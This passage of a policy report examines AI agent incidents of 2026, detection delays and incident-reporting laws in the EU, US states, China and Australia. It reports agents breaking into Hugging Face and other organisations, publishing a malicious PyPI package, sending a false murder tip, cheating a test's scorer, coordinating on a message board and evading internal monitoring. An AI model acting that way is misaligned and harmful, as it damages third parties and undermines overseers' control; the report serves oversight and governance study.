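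A single government could match much of this work, and with legal powers it could learn more about the companies on its territory. But it would struggle to create common definitions, because other countries have little reason to adopt a rival's definitions. The OECD's definition of an AI system shaped the one in the EU's AI law, and if two countries also adopt its definition of an incident, their incident totals become easier to compare. Comparing the Danish and American job studies suggests that the same technology may have different effects under different institutions, which neither country could have learned from its own data.

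International bodies also have more credibility with countries that have no AI industry. A minister in Burkina Faso may reasonably suspect that an American or Chinese institute favours its own country's models. The UN panel has members from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. It also reports harms that testers in richer countries could overlook. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel could include this error only because other researchers had already found it, and nobody is responsible for looking for similar errors.

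## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged that their AI agents had acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission, often during tests. Most of these incidents have at least approximate dates, which makes them a good check on the monitors described so far. The dates show who noticed first and how long the news took to reach the people affected and then the public.

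The delay between an incident and its publication has three parts: the time to detect the incident, the time from detection to telling the affected party, and the time from then to publication. Detection is usually slow because nobody was looking at the right records, whereas slow notification means that a company knew and kept the affected party waiting.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

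Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents first acted against the company early on 9 July and last did so on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

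Hugging Face told the public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring had raised the alarm, that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, and that the company had informed law enforcement. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

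Its staff also had trouble studying the attack, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked their requests. They switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. But they still didn't know which model had powered the agents or who was running it.

OpenAI, by contrast, held the agents' records but had not connected them to any victim. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to files that the agents had stored, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have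 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Hugging Face detected the attack within days but could not tell where it came from. The source was identified only when the company compared information with OpenAI, which could have traced the attack but had not noticed it. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been weaker, OpenAI would still have had its alert of 19 July and the stored credentials, but no known attack to match them to.

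OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research systems. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the responders on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
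- On 5 July, another alert led staff to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some changes, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the three events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The attack on Hugging Face had not yet begun, so none of the three was a sign of it. But the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and a longer halt to the tests might have prevented the break-in.

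### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found by the next day that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests involved were supposed to have no internet connection but did. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic notified all three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

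The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed nothing. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package as ordinary malware after about an hour, and apparently nobody connected it with Anthropic until the company read its own logs.

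Those logs had been available all along. The three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed, so a reviewer reading a small random sample would probably have missed them. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs as the tests ran, or reviewing them more thoroughly afterwards, could have revealed the problem sooner.

The July search also missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) gives the same month. Anthropic found the break-in itself in August because it was preparing for an outside review. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, it came across a batch that the search had left out.

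Anthropic then searched far more widely, according to its later assessment of the four cases (Anthropic, 2026). An automatic first pass over about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result depends on how well that model recognises misconduct by other Claude models. Anthropic also tried some of its new monitors on the old cases, and they would still have missed the one involving PyPI.

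The assessment also corrected Anthropic's first account. In July the company had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything was a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and it regretted making such strong claims about their beliefs. It had published its first report a week after the review began, so the public learned the facts quickly, but with a more favourable interpretation than the evidence later supported.

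### A false murder tip and 20 visa applications

Anthropic next extended its search to less serious cases, in which a model had used real websites in ways the company did not intend. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

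A spam filter caught the false homicide tip before it reached investigators. As with the PyPI package, an automatic defence limited the harm without revealing that an AI agent was responsible. Anthropic found the case on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. On 9 October the police made the incident public and called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic published a report a few hours later. It had already told the police it planned to, so the criticism may have affected the timing but probably not the decision to publish.

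The police described a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. The notice came 81 days after the tip, which is closer to three months than two.

In the same week, the US State Department confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. The department had not processed any of them, and said that nobody had broken into its systems. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from a conservative American outlet, dates 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) puts both batches in 2026. PJ Media's dates are somewhat more credible because it attributes them to a State Department official. Anthropic contacted officials about the applications on 8 October, so the disagreement changes the delay for the batch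 of 19 by a year.

CafeF's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, adds that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents it had found or name the government bodies involved. The company said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their websites. That is a fair reason to withhold the names but not the total, and without the total outsiders cannot tell whether the published examples are most of the cases or a small selection.

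### Australia's Medicare portal and Google's Gemini

Two other cases took months to reach the affected government or the public. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was active on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, which Google confirmed in September after a press report.

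The press is a useful check on a company that would rather keep an incident private, but an unreliable one, because a journalist can publish a story like the one about Gemini only if somebody who knows about it talks or a record leaks.

Anthropic's assessment mentions at least one incident that a public body found, which Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The institute ran the test, so it did not have to wait for Anthropic to search its records. It could not have seen the other incidents this way, because the companies or their contractors ran those tests.

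### How long each stage took

The table below gives the main dates. All are in 2026 unless it states otherwise.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | 16 July (source unknown); 21 July (OpenAI named) |
| OpenAI agent on Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Unclear |
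| Claude in three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Claude in a fourth case | January | August | Unclear | September |
| Gemini in three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| One visa application | May | Unclear | 8 October | 9 October |
| 19 visa applications | August 2025 or August 2026 | Unclear | 8 October | 9 October |

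The next table shows these dates as delays, in days from the start of each event. Where only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible delays. The Hugging Face row uses the dates when OpenAI found the link, told Hugging Face and told the public.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication | Total | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Victim |
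| Medicare portal | 44–74 | 10–40 | Unclear | Unclear | Developer |
| Three organisations (earliest case) | 85–114 | 3 | 3 | 91–120 | Developer |
| Fourth Claude case | 182–242 | Unclear | Unclear | 213–272 | Developer |
| Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 93–152 | Unclear; the press made it public |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 | 9 | 2 | 83 | Developer |
| One visa application | Unclear | Unclear | 1 | 131–161 | Developer |
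| 19 visa applications | Unclear | Unclear | 1 | 404–434, or 39–69 if in 2026 | Developer |

In the cases where all three intervals are known, detection took up most of the delay. It took 72 of the 83 days in the Philadelphia case and over 90% of the total time in the earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would therefore leave most of the delay in these cases unchanged. It could matter more in a case like the Medicare portal, where OpenAI knew about the incident for at least ten days before reporting it.

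Hugging Face detected the break-in within two days of its start, or about four days after the agents' first action against the company. This was much faster than any of the developers' reviews, but Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and AI tools. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing when Anthropic wrote to them, and a small business or a local council would be more like them than like Hugging Face.

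No standing tracker appears to have found any of these incidents first. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor work from news reports, so they could add a case only after someone had published it. METR's more specialised list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, depends on much the same sources. In a June 2026 version, 21 of its 24 incidents from public sources came from Anthropic's system cards and three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR added others from its own tests, and companies had shared two more anonymously. A list like this helps researchers compare cases, but it cannot warn anyone of an incident that the developer has not yet noticed.

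The cases are also connected, because Hugging Face's monitoring set off much of the year's detection. Hugging Face's discovery helped OpenAI trace its agents. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to begin the review that turned up the three break-ins and most of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October. For Anthropic's earlier incidents, the delay depends mainly on how long before July they happened. The January case might have stayed hidden for much longer if Hugging Face had not caught its intruders.

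These are only the incidents that came to light, so the delays and the mix of channels may not be typical. Incidents that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing. If an agent broke into a company in mid-September 2026 and its developer took 200 days to notice, the incident would not come to light until April 2027. Anthropic accounts for most of the rows partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, and a developer that never searched would have none. Most known cases also come from tests, where the developer keeps detailed records. It doesn't have such records when customers run open-weight models themselves.

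### What outsiders could examine in the Hugging Face case

Most of the detailed evidence about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face comes from OpenAI's own records. OpenAI let three outsiders study some of these records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their findings appeared in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

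The reviewers had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test's design had contributed to the attack. The reviewers found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They also concluded that the test's design had contributed, because many tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

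For this they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the board. They could interview staff, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on OpenAI to supply the data they asked for. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it, because most were missing small parts. The check was sensible, but it could not detect anything missing from both the transcripts and the board data, since OpenAI supplied both.

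The reviewers originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fix gaps in the data, and each time they substantially expanded and revised their report. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. If the review had ended after two days, it would have been much less reliable, and readers would have had little way to know that.

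The reviewers could not run new experiments on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. The three reviewers also had far too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, analyse most of it. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. A commenter under a LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that this method would fail completely if the models really were scheming together. The objection is sound, though the reviewers saw no specific sign of deception in the analysis and could not have covered the material in six days without AI.

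The agreement placed several important subjects outside their remit:

- the agents' use of message boards during training since May
- the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- the full extent of the security breach
- whether the case was part of a broader pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour
- the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes

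CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped OpenAI check its security findings. But OpenAI had brought it in as an adviser, alongside outside lawyers, so it was not an independent reviewer reporting to the public.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report, except a general description of their scope and terms. The reviewers said the text noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. One note marks the removal of details about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which might have helped explain where the behaviour came from. METR considers such an explanation an essential part of a full investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to be able to trace misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies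 would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months.

Anthropic agreed to a broader review of its four break-ins. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. It may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms let METR look for a pattern, which the reviewers at OpenAI could not do.

The limits on the Hugging Face review matter most for the warnings that came before the attack. OpenAI set the review period to begin on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later, and the task did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards. According to a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the reviewers also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside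 their remit. They therefore could not assess why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June, or why the tests resumed two days after the alert of 5 July. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of both decisions.

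## What laws already make AI companies report

Companies chose what to disclose about most of the incidents of 2026, but the law is starting to limit that choice. The European Union and three American states now require companies to report information to an authority or face a penalty. The EU's law is the broadest. The three states share a definition of "incident" that is so narrow it excludes nearly everything known to have gone wrong in 2026.

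### Four laws compared

The state entries in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
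| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or chosen by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who has the fullest duties | Any provider of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California |
| What they report | Large models, serious incidents, documents on request | Critical safety incidents, risks from internal use | The same, plus owners and contacts | The same as New York |
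| To whom | The Commission and its AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What becomes public | List of the largest models, summaries of training data | Safety frameworks, a report on each new model, yearly incident totals from 2027 | The same, with totals from 2028 | The same, with totals by 2029, plus redacted audits |
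| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, is above the EU threshold but below the American one. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a law applies to a model near a threshold. California's lawmakers seem to have foreseen this problem. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to the law's definitions and consider whether outsiders can check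 which companies the law covers.

All three states require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but they penalize only large developers for not reporting them. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, fail to report a serious incident, and owe no fine under any of these acts.

The fines are also small for the companies that do face them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a developer that barely counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. Under the EU's rule, a company with €50 billion in turnover could owe up to €1.5 billion.

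New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It is closer to California's law than the original, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's. The act lets the new office write regulations and invites it to consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could require more reporting without passing another law.

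### Notification in Europe and registration in China

The EU's AI Act gives officials some warning of new models. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training has finished. A company may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, and it may add models that no company has reported.

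This is close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested to the British government in 2023. The threshold also relies on the kind of estimate that private monitors make. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Epoch AI's estimate that training a model that large then cost tens of millions of euros.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the providers of these models and fine those that refuse. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work but needs the developer's consent. The documents providers must keep for the AI Office include the model's training compute and its known or estimated energy consumption. The office could therefore ask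 for figures that Epoch has to infer from chip counts and benchmark scores, though it might not publish them.

The Act is much weaker on unreleased models. Its rules apply to models on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that they exclude models used only for research, development or prototyping before launch. It is less clear how far the Act covers a finished model that a company keeps for its own staff. A developer could probably argue for some time that such a model was still part of its research.

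Article 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Other serious incidents have deadlines of up to 15 days. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

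A European report should also be far more informative than an American one. Signatories of the Code have to describe the sequence of events, the harm, the people affected, the model's part in it, the root cause and the company's response. The three states require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it, and their reporting forms also cover whether the incident involved internal use. The Code also directs signatories to look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases. This could help a company learn of harm missing from its own logs, but not of incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed.

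Under China's main compulsory scheme, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The application covers the sources of the training data and tests of whether the model produces banned content, including political content. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, which numbered 346 by the end of March 2025. A developer that uses a model only for research or inside the company does not need to register it. The scheme gives Chinese officials a better list of public AI services than most governments have, but it was built to control content, and the list alone does not show which models could help someone attack a computer network.

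### Reports on models that only staff can use

The state laws cover some internal deployment. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, unless it writes to the office with another reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois, the authority has to agree to a different schedule.

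These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

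Developers can therefore comply without revealing much about their most advanced systems. METR's November report on Anthropic, for example, covered three finished models that nobody outside the company could use. California requires a public report when a company makes a new model available to others, but not when it keeps the model in-house. The confidential summary covers only the risks the company has assessed, and the act gives the office no right to see the tests behind it. A summary could be accurate and still omit how much the new models were speeding up the company's research.

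The public will learn even less. California exempts the summaries from its public records law and requires the office to restrict them to staff who need to know. The office's yearly public report will cover only incidents. New York's may also include other information its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could cover internal use. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a description of weak controls would help an attacker, but California's office will have to judge the summaries without outside researchers to point out what is missing.

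Employees are another source of information. California and Illinois protect staff who handle the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger, or a violation of the law, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These sections would not protect someone for telling an outside evaluator such as METR the same thing. That limit matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October. The New York text has no comparable protection.

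### Company promises and the Illinois audit

All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These frameworks used to be voluntary, but a company that ignores its own can now be fined. The company still writes the framework and can change it, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic removed a promise to pause in February 2026, and a developer could lawfully do the same under these laws by explaining why.

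From 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes.

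The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, not whether its models are safe. A company that respects weak limits in its framework could therefore receive a favourable audit. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, though it cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear how these rules would apply to a firm such as Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic and owns one of Anthropic's evaluators.

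Suitable auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that ordinary auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The state also may not see everything the auditor writes. The company publishes a redacted report and sends the same version to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The company can keep the redactions the act allows even when they ask for access.

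### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count in California

California's law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
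- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

The breach hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could not meet any of the first three conditions. The fourth is more arguable, because the agents had taken control of an internal OpenAI service before the attack and the test was not designed to provoke deception. But it applies only if the behaviour involved deceiving OpenAI and made a catastrophe materially more likely. California officials said the incident did not reach the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance institute GovAI.

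The other cases of 2026 would not have to be reported either, because as far as is known, neither the false murder tip nor the visa applications nor the break-ins by Claude and Gemini killed or injured anyone. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California, so their laws will not close this gap when they take effect in January. The 72-hour reporting deadline does not apply to events outside the definition.

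Even a broader definition would not shorten detection, the slowest stage, because in all three states the deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the laws had covered the false tip, the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police would have been within California's limit but six days over New York's. In New York and Illinois, having enough facts for a reasonable belief starts the deadline, so a company at least can't delay it by putting off a formal decision.

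None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. The report goes to a state authority, which may pass it to other parts of government. Australia's health department or a small company with a hacked database would have to rely on officials there to tell them.

### What the authorities have received so far

Little information about incidents is public. California's office is not expected to publish anonymous incident totals before January 2027. If only one or two incidents qualify, officials may have to remove most of the detail to avoid identifying the company. New York's reports are due to start in January 2028. Illinois has until January 2029 to publish its first, so the public could wait two years to learn of an incident in early 2027.

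GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, and the Code of Practice sets a specific deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. But it is unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to give notice, since about 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally. GovAI also notes that after a company reports an incident, the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

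The Commission has also begun using its new powers to request information from companies. Officials could learn a good deal from the answers, but the Act protects trade secrets in them, and outsiders may learn little unless the Commission opens a case.

GovAI concludes from the year's incidents that current rules do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or used to make other systems safer, and it makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column gives examples from the incidents already described, which are not taken from GovAI's summary.

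| Recommendation | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI had three alerts in the weeks before the breach |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Most of the known incidents happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI could limit what the outside reviewers examined |
| Make agents easier to trace to their operators | Hugging Face could not tell who was running the agents |
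| Specify which data developers must keep | Most of the transcripts the reviewers received had small gaps |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI waited at least ten days to tell Australia |
| Require fixes, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI restarted its tests two days after an alert |

Near misses are probably the most valuable addition to reporting requirements. A regulator who had received OpenAI's alert of 27 June could have asked why the tests were continuing. Deciding what to leave out is difficult. In its wider search, Anthropic found 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access and only four incidents it considered serious. If developers reported every oddity, officials would struggle to find the important ones.

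The second recommendation addresses a smaller gap than it might seem to, at least in the United States. California's reporting form must already cover whether an incident was associated with internal use, so events inside a company can count as reportable incidents. They usually don't qualify because nobody died. Adding tests and internal use to the definition would achieve little unless lawmakers also lowered the level of harm required.

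Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a candid report can show what failed and what the engineers knew, which helps prevent the next incident but also helps anyone who wants to sue. In Illinois, a developer must report incidents to the Attorney General, who can also take it to court for breaking the act. Complete immunity would be too generous to careless companies, but a limited promise not to use a report as evidence if it was filed promptly might lead companies to report incidents they would otherwise argue fell below the threshold.

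### From a federal order to a federal demand

The United States briefly had a national reporting requirement that covered training itself. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity.

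President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finished it. The reporting duty, like AI Watch, had no statute of its own, so the next president could cancel it in a day. The three state laws do not replace it, because none requires a developer to announce a planned training run or publish how much compute it used.

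Federal policy since then has relied mostly on cooperation. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. The White House took a firmer tone in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm, Hoefer reports. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents.

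No statute or regulation appears to support that "must". Unlike the four laws above, the demand came with no published definition of an incident, deadline in hours or penalty. Companies may still comply, since the government is a customer and can put pressure on them in other ways. The administration could also try to use the Defense Production Act, as Biden did. Until it issues a binding rule, however, a developer that discloses an incident late won't clearly be breaking a federal reporting law.

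The day after the task force's meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Their guidance includes the kind of definitions that the task force's demand lacked.

A "super intelligence control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or security measures its operator had set. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but not behaviour that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

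The Hugging Face breach easily fits the definition of a control incident. The episode in May, when OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission, probably fits it too. Companies in the United States must therefore follow a poor definition, although a good one exists that they may ignore.

The guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and stronger controls before the system restarts. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July would have been easier to judge with such a record. Companies can report incidents and near misses to all three agencies, but they have no duty to do so.

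State law can give federal guidance some legal force. California's office may formally recognise a federal guidance document whose standards for reporting critical incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, and failing to meet its standards becomes a violation of California law. Illinois has a similar rule but also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. New York requires copies of any reports that go to federal authorities. The California and Illinois rules depend on companies opting in, and few would choose a broader definition unless they gained something else, such as a single form for every state.

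### Australia's plan after the Medicare incident

Australia intends to go further than American federal policy. On 10 November 2026 its government announced a law that would require frontier AI companies to notify it "rapidly" of incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. Companies would also have to identify and manage serious risks, maintain security controls throughout development, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce the law with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

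The government released the 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident on the same day. The review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' or users' intentions) and of cyber incidents involving agents. It also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. The government accepted all 18 recommendations.

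A parliamentary committee had written to the prime minister on 12 October with its own early advice, and each of the six announced duties matches one of its recommendations. The committee also wanted to expand "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. The announcement does not mention these protections, but the government accepted the review's similar recommendation, so the final law may include them.

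Much of the plan is still undecided. Piper Alderman lists the missing parts, including which companies the law would cover, what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is and how large the penalties would be. If Australia copied California's definition of an incident, the law would not cover the event that prompted the plan.

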